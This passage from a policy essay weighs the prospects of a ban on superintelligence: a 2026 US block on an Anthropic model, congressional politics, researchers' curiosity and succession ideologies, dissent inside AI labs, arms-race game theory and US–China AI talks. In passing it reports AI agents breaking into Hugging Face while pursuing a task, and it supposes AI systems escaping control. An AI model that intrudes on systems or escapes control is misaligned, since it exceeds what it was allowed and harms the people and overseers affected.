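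Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique over 99% of the time, though it also refused more harmless requests. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company also agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the controls. During the same weeks, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without a formal order. Altman complained that this wasn't quite the process he would have chosen.

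Bove thinks Anthropic had several reasons to make peace. It relied heavily on federal contracts, and it was preparing to sell shares to investors who wouldn't like a company whose main product the government could switch off at any moment. If a halt depended on companies' cooperation, a hostile president could use the same pressure to get it, and that pressure would grow as AI companies needed more money from public markets.

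### The power to stop AI and the will to use it

The June block is strong evidence that an American president can stop a company from offering a frontier model, and do it in one evening, without a new law, a vote in Congress or a treaty. Anthropic was among the most valuable private companies in the world, yet it obeyed an order that it considered wrong and that may have been unlawful. Kurzweil's view that a ban would simply push work underground doesn't fit a company that has hundreds of millions of customers and is preparing a share sale.

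But the order stopped people from using the model, while the 1998 forecast is about building one. Anthropic's American employees could keep working on its successor. Losing access to the model would have hampered the company's foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein warned that a long ban on them would make it hard to recruit the people AI companies need. A president could probably slow an American laboratory considerably that way, or could try to require government permission for training. Unlike in June, the courts would then have time to decide whether the law allows it.

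Officials were worried about hackers, and nobody in the administration was trying to prevent superintelligence. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that when Lutnick approved Fable, he said the aim was to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". The block also hurt the government's own programme to sell American AI to allies, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Some European lawmakers called the block a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to build its own systems. These problems gave the administration reasons to end the block quickly, and the president had little reason to continue it because he saw AI mainly as an American advantage.

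Similarly, but on a smaller scale, Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and allowed it back about four weeks later, after OpenAI made changes to protect users' privacy. In both cases officials objected to something the company could fix, whereas a government that thought superintelligence was uncontrollable would have no such fix to accept.

Reforming the process could make it less useful for halting AI development. The Atlantic Council article proposes public criteria, a written finding of broad and ongoing harm, and emergency orders that expire after thirty days unless the government has new evidence. These are sensible protections against a president who punishes disfavoured companies, but they would also make it hard to stop AI over a danger that hasn't yet caused harm. The blocking power that Amodei proposed in June, written into law with safeguards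 against favouritism, would be a sounder basis for a long restriction than export control.

### The chances of an American ban

The new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats plan bills to require independent testing of advanced models, to clarify when companies are liable for harm, and to protect households from higher electricity bills. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts is preparing the first two, and Senator Chuck Schumer, the expected majority leader, has made energy costs a priority. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, wants an independent agency to police AI companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports that by 4 December the party was arguing that AI's rapid growth demanded action. These proposals would regulate AI development, and most party leaders have not called for anything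 as strict as the Sanders–Casar ban.

Even the milder bills would be hard to pass. Most need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, including many Republicans. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favour light regulation. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, however, told Reuters that the probability of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate", because a crisis could overcome the president's opposition and because Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that have to pass every year. Attaching rules to such bills suits a testing requirement better than a ban, since a president is more likely to sign a spending bill with a small unwelcome addition than one that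 closes down frontier AI.

Share prices roughly indicate how likely investors think a ban is. Suppose a lasting ban would cost Anthropic three-quarters of its value. Investors who bought at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and saw a 50% chance of a ban must have thought the company would be worth $2.4 trillion without one. If they saw a 5% chance, they need only have thought it would be worth about $1.56 trillion. The price is compatible with both beliefs, but $2.4 trillion is more than the most optimistic figure reported before the sale, so the 5% estimate is more plausible. Investors may still be wrong about politics, and they have little reason to think carefully about a ban that might come after they have sold their shares.

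Without a disaster, the chance of a federal law against superintelligence before January 2029 is perhaps one or two per cent. Congress would need enough votes to override a veto, or the president would have to change his mind. A severe accident could raise the odds a great deal, partly because a frightened president wouldn't have to wait for Congress. The next president will inherit the power Trump used in June, and could use it against every American frontier company on the first day in office.

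## Curiosity and ideology among those who build AI

A presidential order can close a laboratory, but the people who worked there will still know how to build AI, and some will still want to. In 1998, Bostrom listed curiosity and ideology alongside short-term profit as forces behind superintelligence. Curiosity and ideology are harder to measure than money, and much of the evidence about them comes from what researchers say about themselves.

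### "Technically sweet"

Robert Oppenheimer gave the best-known account of scientific curiosity in April 1954, at the hearing that led to the loss of his security clearance. He told the board that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He was explaining why he had stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 a committee he chaired had advised against a crash programme to build one. Early in 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found an elegant design, and the committee's objections faded.

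But President Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950, a year before anyone had the elegant design, because the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Curiosity helped end the scientists' resistance after the government had already decided to proceed because of this rivalry.

The atomic bomb project provides better evidence for curiosity. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. The most common reason was that they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Rotblat was remembering conversations from forty years earlier, and he disapproved of the answer, but it fits what Oppenheimer said.

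Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks led to today's AI, said much the same to Bostrom in 2015. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) describes their conversation after a conference at the Royal Society in London. When Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

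Hinton also said that AI wouldn't arrive before 2070, when he would have been 122. By 2023 he thought it might come much sooner, and he left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers. He told Cade Metz of the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Metz noted that Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when people asked about the risks, and no longer did. Hinton has since signed the Statement on Superintelligence. His concern evidently outweighed his curiosity once the danger seemed close, though at 75, having already made his main discoveries, he had less to give up than a younger scientist.

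*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes what someone in mid-career might lose by giving up AI work. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who wrote a book about neural networks, worked largely on AI from 2011 to 2015 and then began to doubt that he should. He calls science "a core part of my identity", tied to his curiosity and his drive to create, and says the conflict was sometimes gut-wrenching. He thought about becoming an anti-AI activist and about taking his book offline, but decided these would be hasty gestures.

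If a ban requires researchers to give up part of who they are, many will look for reasons to think it unnecessary. Legislators will hear those reasons because they rely on researchers for technical advice. But Nielsen, despite his attachment to science, reached the unwelcome conclusion that if discovery continues under present institutions, somebody will probably find a cheap and easy way to cause a catastrophe. He thinks superintelligence would make this happen sooner.

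### What curiosity can do without money

A curious person can't train a frontier model at home. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips costs roughly $300,000 and can perform about 10^23 training operations in a year. It would take about a century to complete a run of 10^25 operations, the level at which the Sanders–Casar pause would apply. Anyone who wants to work at the frontier therefore needs an employer with a data centre, and a government can easily find such an employer.

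Better algorithms could change this. If they improved for ten years at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the same server could do the equivalent of that run in less than a day. A ban on research would slow the improvement, since much of it comes from well-funded laboratories, but inventing an algorithm takes less equipment than training a frontier model. Hinton and a few others kept working on neural networks through decades when the field had little money and most colleagues thought the approach hopeless. In 2012 he and two of his students won an image-recognition contest with a network trained on two graphics cards made for video games, which helped start the present boom.

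Curious researchers kept working on the ideas without much money, but progress was slow until the hardware became cheap. Someone working alone under a ban would also have help that Hinton didn't, because existing models can already write software and prove theorems.

Researchers driven by curiosity can switch to other work more easily than investors who have already paid for a data centre. A researcher who can't study larger models can study why existing ones misbehave, or use them to work on proteins or number theory, and may find that just as interesting.

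### Machines as heirs

Bostrom had probably met people who wouldn't mind machines displacing humans before he wrote about them. Khatchadourian reports that in 1996 Bostrom joined an online discussion group run by the Extropy Institute in California. The Extropians were libertarians who hoped technology would end disease and even death, and they wanted superintelligence for that purpose.

The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose figures Bostrom used, supplied the vocabulary for the idea of machine heirs in *Mind Children* (1988). He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would learn from people and then outgrow them. In *Robot* (1999) he wrote that people should give these descendants every advantage and "bow out" when they could no longer contribute. He also argued against a ban on the grounds that if everyone agreed to give up progress, humanity would die out anyway, from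 an asteroid, a new disease or the expansion of the Sun. This is a good reason to develop better technology eventually, but a poor one for refusing a fifty-year delay, because asteroids large enough to threaten everybody arrive many millions of years apart.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, calls the handover from humans to AI "succession". In a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, he urged people to embrace it and prepare for it. In 2025 he gave his reasons to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole and people don't agree about how to run the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. His argument depends on the first claim, because people who could decide together might decide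 not to continue. He offered little evidence for that claim, though he could have cited the failure of the cloning treaty.

Such views have the most effect when somebody in charge of a company holds them. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recounts an argument at a party between Elon Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page. Page defended digital life as a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and accused Musk of being "speciesist" for putting humans first. Page and Sergey Brin together control a majority of the votes at Google's parent company. If Tegmark remembered the conversation accurately, at least one person with power over a leading laboratory might not see the replacement of humans as a failure.

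Some people have adopted the name "Cosmists", de Garis's term for those who want to build superhuman machines. Ben Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), a reply to the Statement on Superintelligence, takes a similar position. Its writer believes humanity has a cosmic destiny and duty to give birth to "our superintelligent mind children", and finds it "mandatory for us to strongly oppose" any ban on the research.

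But the Mindplex writer, a committed believer in mind children, also concedes that people who think this way "are not powerful" and can play only a minor role. The writer expects a ban to fail mostly because investors want returns, the Pentagon wants superiority, and no Western leader will risk falling behind.

Someone can welcome a machine successor and still want to slow AI development. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. He fears that an AI race would produce an unworthy one, and he wants international coordination to prevent that.

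### Accelerationists and libertarians

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) started on Twitter in 2022. Two pseudonymous founders published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that July. One of them, "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. The founders argue that physics favours arrangements of matter that capture and use more energy, that life, markets and intelligence are such arrangements, and that people should help the process along. They declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life, which would allow for a future without humans. Many people who put "e/acc" in their profiles probably meant only that they liked growth and disliked regulation.

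Even if the founders are right about the physics, the existence of a physical tendency doesn't mean that anyone should assist it.

The investor Marc Andreessen, who paid for much of the industry's election campaign, named Beff Jezos among the "patron saints" of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). But his own case for AI is about human welfare. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that allowing deaths that AI would have prevented is "a form of murder". In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published a few months earlier, he argued that AI is code that people own and control, and that "it doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive".

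Andreessen's charge of murder depends on that denial. Suppose AI will eventually prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, so that a year's delay means 30 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill more than 8 billion people. The delay would then be expected to prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.4 percentage points. Andreessen can reject this only by holding that the risk is close to zero, or that waiting wouldn't reduce it. A machine can also do harm without being alive or wanting anything, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did while trying to complete a task.

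Libertarians object instead that a state strong enough to stop AI would be too strong. Max More, who helped found the Extropy Institute, argued in *The Proactionary Principle* (2004) that the freedom to innovate is so valuable that anyone who wants to restrict it should have to prove the case. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, the investor Peter Thiel worried that constant talk of existential risk would frighten people into accepting a world government. People who think AI is dangerous can also accept this objection, so it may persuade more people outside the industry than talk of mind children does. But distrust of the state can also be a reason to support a halt. A libertarian who shares the fear Hinton expressed in 2015 might prefer that nobody, including the Pentagon, build superintelligence.

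| | Will machines replace people? | View of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Yes, as children succeed their parents | Fatal in the long run |
| Sutton | Yes, or AI-enhanced people will | Doubts that humanity can agree on one |
| Mindplex | Hopes that people will still matter | Opposes any ban |
| Founders of e/acc | Possibly, and they don't mind | Opposed |
| Faggella | Yes, eventually | Wants coordination before anyone builds a successor |
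| Andreessen | No, people will stay in control | Considers delay deadly |
| More | Hopes that people will enhance themselves | Puts the burden of proof on its supporters |

A severe accident could split this group. If an AI system plainly escaped control and killed people, it would be strong evidence against Andreessen's view, and some of his followers might change sides. It wouldn't refute Moravec or Sutton, who expect people to lose control in the end. But their view would be the hardest to defend in public, because few politicians could tell frightened voters not to worry about being replaced.

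### Biologists who stopped

Scientists have occasionally postponed work that fascinated them. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying cancer-virus genes or new antibiotic resistance might escape. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique and had as much reason as anyone to be curious about it. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

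In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the experiments resume, with stricter precautions for riskier ones. In 1976 the American government issued guidelines based on their plan, and it relaxed them over the following years. So the researchers delayed their discoveries only briefly, and they expected to go back to work. In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, Berg doubted that the same approach would work for newer disputes. Most of the scientists at Asilomar had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, while many of their successors worked for companies.

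In 2024, biologists asked for something closer to a ban on mirror life. Living things build their proteins and DNA from molecules that have a particular handedness, as gloves do, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite versions. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science* that December, 38 scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that it could spread through people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create one unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her own project to make a mirror cell.

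Adamala and her colleagues stopped working toward mirror bacteria at least a decade before anyone was likely to create them. But they had no product to lose, no government was demanding the bacteria, and they could still study ordinary synthetic cells. Their decision is good evidence that fear can outweigh curiosity when researchers have few other reasons to continue.

### Dissent inside the companies

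AI researchers who stop have more to lose. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Jacob Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he thought was more cautious. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) describes his reasoning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon said that researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under that pressure, though he didn't call it fake.

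Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, but he stayed at the company. Common Dreams reported that Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, also agreed with Coxon. If the most worried people leave one at a time, the companies can replace them, and those who remain will on average be more willing to continue.

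Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, explained why developers keep going when they believe their technology could cause extinction. In remarks that Common Dreams quoted, he named commercial incentives and the belief that they are racing against less responsible developers. Curiosity may still play a part, since not everyone is as frank about it as Hinton was, but Marks didn't mention it and evidently thought money and rivalry were enough of an explanation.

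More employees have asked for a slower pace. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement that asked the American government for help, lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

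But the statement asks only for tools that could slow automated AI research if necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it doesn't call for a stop or pause and that the signatories disagree with one another. Signing it was also fairly safe. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A proposal to ban superintelligence is harder for employees to support, since it would end the project their employers are built around. The staff who endorsed one such proposal, the Sanders–Casar bill, were a small group by comparison (Betz, 2026, *Employees at AI companies back Bernie Sanders bill cracking down on development*).

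Soon afterwards OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By 1 October the company had told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The researchers replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

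Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. On 9 October OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", without saying exactly what the three had disclosed.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company needs to protect secrets, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule for good reasons. The three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If other employees share that fear, they will be slower to report problems, whichever account is accurate. Joy wanted scientists to blow the whistle on colleagues who broke a ban, and few will do so if they expect to lose their jobs.

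AI company employees have power when they act together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he was back within days. Many of them also expected to sell shares soon at a high price. AI company employees have not acted on that scale in support of a halt.

### What surveys of researchers found

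Frontier companies employ only a small part of the field. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its report *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. About 70% opposed a halt to AGI research that would last until such systems could be fully controlled. But 77% thought it more important to design AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than to pursue AGI directly.

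The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts between August and October 2024 and found that 47% were more excited than concerned about AI's growing role in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. But 56% of the experts were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, almost the same share as among the public.

The largest of these surveys is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, who questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. They asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's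 wording, put the chance at 10% or more.

Only about 15% of the people Grace's team contacted took part, and all three surveys came before the incidents and rapid progress of 2026, so researchers may be more worried now. At the time, though, researchers' views were closer to those of voters who preferred safety standards than to those of voters who wanted a ban. If a government had announced a halt then, most of its own technical advisers would probably have objected.

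### Whether these motives could defeat a ban

Curiosity and ideology probably couldn't defeat a ban that the leading governments seriously wanted to enforce, partly because neither provides the money for data centres. Biologists have given up fascinating work when they were frightened and nobody was offering them large sums to continue, and most AI researchers would presumably obey the law. Few people seem to want machines to replace humanity, and they would struggle to persuade others.

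These motives matter more when they combine with profit and rivalry. Curiosity helps companies recruit talented people, including some who think the work may kill them. Ideology lets an investor believe that what makes him rich also saves lives, so he may fight a ban harder than he would for profit alone. Ideology can also matter when few people hold it, because a founder with voting control of a company can act without persuading the public, and an adviser needs to persuade only a president. If a ban is close to passing, a handful of such people might stop it.

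Curiosity may matter more the longer a halt lasts. A halt of twenty years has to outlast the companies' hopes of resuming business, but over a century it also has to outlast the curiosity of students who find the old papers and wonder whether the ideas would work. Forgetting could help sustain a halt somewhat. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that much of the skill of designing nuclear weapons is never written down, so if designers stopped practising and teaching it, their successors would have to reinvent part of it. AI researchers also have unwritten skills, but they have published far more than weapons designers did, and any models left running during a halt could teach much of it to anyone who asked.

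## Rivalry between states

Fear of a foreign rival gives governments a reason to fund AI even when the public dislikes it and investors lose interest. The third step to a halt, in which rival states join, depends mostly on the United States and China, because their companies build nearly all frontier models.

### Why a state might race towards something it fears

In Grace's games, losing to a rival was as bad as extinction. In a game that values these outcomes separately, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to halt. Winning the race is worth W and losing it is worth L. If both halt, each gets H, which is less than W because neither gains an advantage. If either races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that lowers both states' payoffs by D. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

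Suppose the rival halts. A state that races alone can expect (1 − p)W − pD, and a state that halts gets H. Halting is better when

p > (W − H) / (W + D)

With W = 100, H = 60 and D = 300, the threshold is 40/400, or 10%.

Now suppose the rival races. The catastrophe may happen whatever the other state does, so pD appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Joining the race replaces certain defeat with an even chance of victory, and it pays as long as winning beats losing, even if p is 50%. With L set at 0, one state's payoffs are:

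| | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Races while the rival halts | 80 | 20 |
| Both halt | 60 | 60 |
| Both race | 32.5 | −20 |
| Halts while the rival races | −15 | −60 |

At 5%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint halt to a joint race. Each therefore has little reason to trust the other's promise to halt unless breaking it would bring a penalty.

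At a 20% risk, each state wants to halt if the other will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare. By these figures, a state should halt if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will, and race otherwise. Leaders who fear AI more need less assurance that their rival will halt. A state would have to be about 85% sure at a 12% risk, but only 14% sure at a 50% risk.

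But fear of AI would prevent a race only if both leaders felt it. If one puts the risk from AI at 2% and the other at 20%, the first will race, and the second, knowing this, will race too.

Fear of the rival, however, makes a state less willing to halt. If living under a victorious rival is worth −200 instead of 0, a state facing a 20% risk has to be 75% sure that the other will halt before it does so itself. Making a halt more attractive would help. If both countries could keep most of the benefits of AI without superintelligence, raising the value of a halt, H, to 90, the threshold between the two games would fall from 10% to 2.5%. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

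*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. In its model, the prospect of coming second removes the value of waiting, and the players race however large the shared catastrophe is. The two-state game gives the same answer once the rival is racing, but only because it assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each project instead carries an independent 20% risk, the combined risk from two projects is 36%. Joining the race is then worth −76 and staying out −60, so a state should halt even if its rival won't.

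*Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticizes the prisoner's dilemma on similar grounds. It argues that racing sacrifices safety for speed, that people may overestimate the prize, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. A game in which both players choose once, without seeing each other's move, leaves out that last effect, because real governments watch each other for years.

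### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the danger of an AI race depends on the competitors' behavior. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is high, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

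A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start out completely safe. If one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, and winning instead of losing is worth 1, so it gains 0.01. It also loses 0.005, because the cut adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The team comes out ahead by cutting safety, and the other team reasons the same way. As both become less safe, winning is worth less, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At s = 0.5 the gain from a further cut equals the loss, so both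 teams stop there, with a 50% risk of disaster.

With enmity at 0.5, the first cut in safety would gain a team only 0.005, which is no more than the team would lose by it, so neither team cuts safety and the risk is zero. In general, if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, safety settles at µ/(en), or at 1 if µ/(en) is greater than 1.

The formula also explains why more teams make the race more dangerous. One team among five wins only a fifth of the time, so it seldom pays for its own recklessness, but cutting safety improves its chances just as much as before. With µ = 1, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

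| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and it sets its safety level s at its lead divided by the enmity e. Two teams' capabilities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, differ by a third on average, so at full enmity the winner's average safety is a third and the risk is 67%. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak. At lower enmity, also knowing the rival's capability can reduce the danger, because a team with a large lead learns that it can take more care and still win.

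Adding teams can also reduce the danger in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. A weak and therefore reckless team is then less likely to win. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper that models the same three conditions, finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a large chance of victory, as it might well in a race to superintelligence.

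Governments already know a good deal about each other's AI from published test scores and from spies. If the model is right, talks in which they compare capabilities could make matters worse by revealing how close the race is. But the model does not cover the effect of learning that a rival has stopped, because no team in it can decide not to build. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

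The direction of the model's result matters more than its percentages, which depend on an arbitrary µ and are not forecasts. Racing raises p, and in the two-state game a high enough p turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A dangerous enough race therefore gives both states a reason to end it, if they recognize the danger.

### Trump's answer to the slowdown

President Trump replied to Amodei's call for a slowdown the next day, 13 September 2026. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising fears of "things that won't happen". He accepted that AI needed some regulation but did not say what kind. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He repeated that last claim to the UN General Assembly later that month, with "superintelligence"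 in place of "AI".

In terms of the game, Trump sets p near zero and the gap between winning and losing very large. Given those beliefs, racing is the right choice whatever China does, so no assurance from Beijing would change it. He also said that winning would help deal with AI's risks, which makes safety another reason to race.

House Speaker Mike Johnson took a softer line. He wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", but thought that losing the lead to China would threaten national security. Many American politicians probably hold a similar view, which allows for testing and talks but rules out a halt that China doesn't join.

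### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping have discussed AI at three summits in 2026. After the first, in Beijing in May, their governments arranged talks that Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. The teams met shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

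At the Washington summit of 23–25 September, China and the United States agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Both governments published these commitments in nearly identical words. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists them seventh of eight items.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, which calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the dialogue isn't necessarily about machines that surpass people.

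Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described American hopes for the next round in a speech on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

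Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. He said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip.

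BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, but doesn't say what the guardrails are. China's official report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention such an agreement. In it, Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control".

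| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Agreed in September | The same | Yes, from both governments |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | The same | Yes, without procedures |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Only a general call for human control | No |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Agreed in principle | Not mentioned | No |
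| Any limit on AI development | None | None | No |

Even the military understanding may add little. Xi and President Biden had already affirmed in writing in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more operations, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work. Neither government gives up a capability it wants, since few generals would want a machine to run a war. All of this is at or below the easiest level on Amodei's scale of possible agreements.

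The Cuban missile crisis frightened the American and Soviet leaders at the same time and about the same thing. Their governments agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. The hotline didn't cause the treaty, but both followed the crisis. A channel for reporting AI incidents could help create similar shared alarm if a Chinese or American system escaped control and the other government heard about it at once and in enough detail. It would have no effect if the government whose system had escaped didn't report it.

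### What China says and what it does

Xi's public position is more cautious than Trump's. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he argued for shared rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. He repeated his call for human control in Washington and Shenzhen. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. China also signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that frontier AI might do "catastrophic" harm.

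None of these statements calls for a halt. Xi has not said whether "under human control" means that nobody should build a superintelligence until they can control it, or only that developers should be careful.

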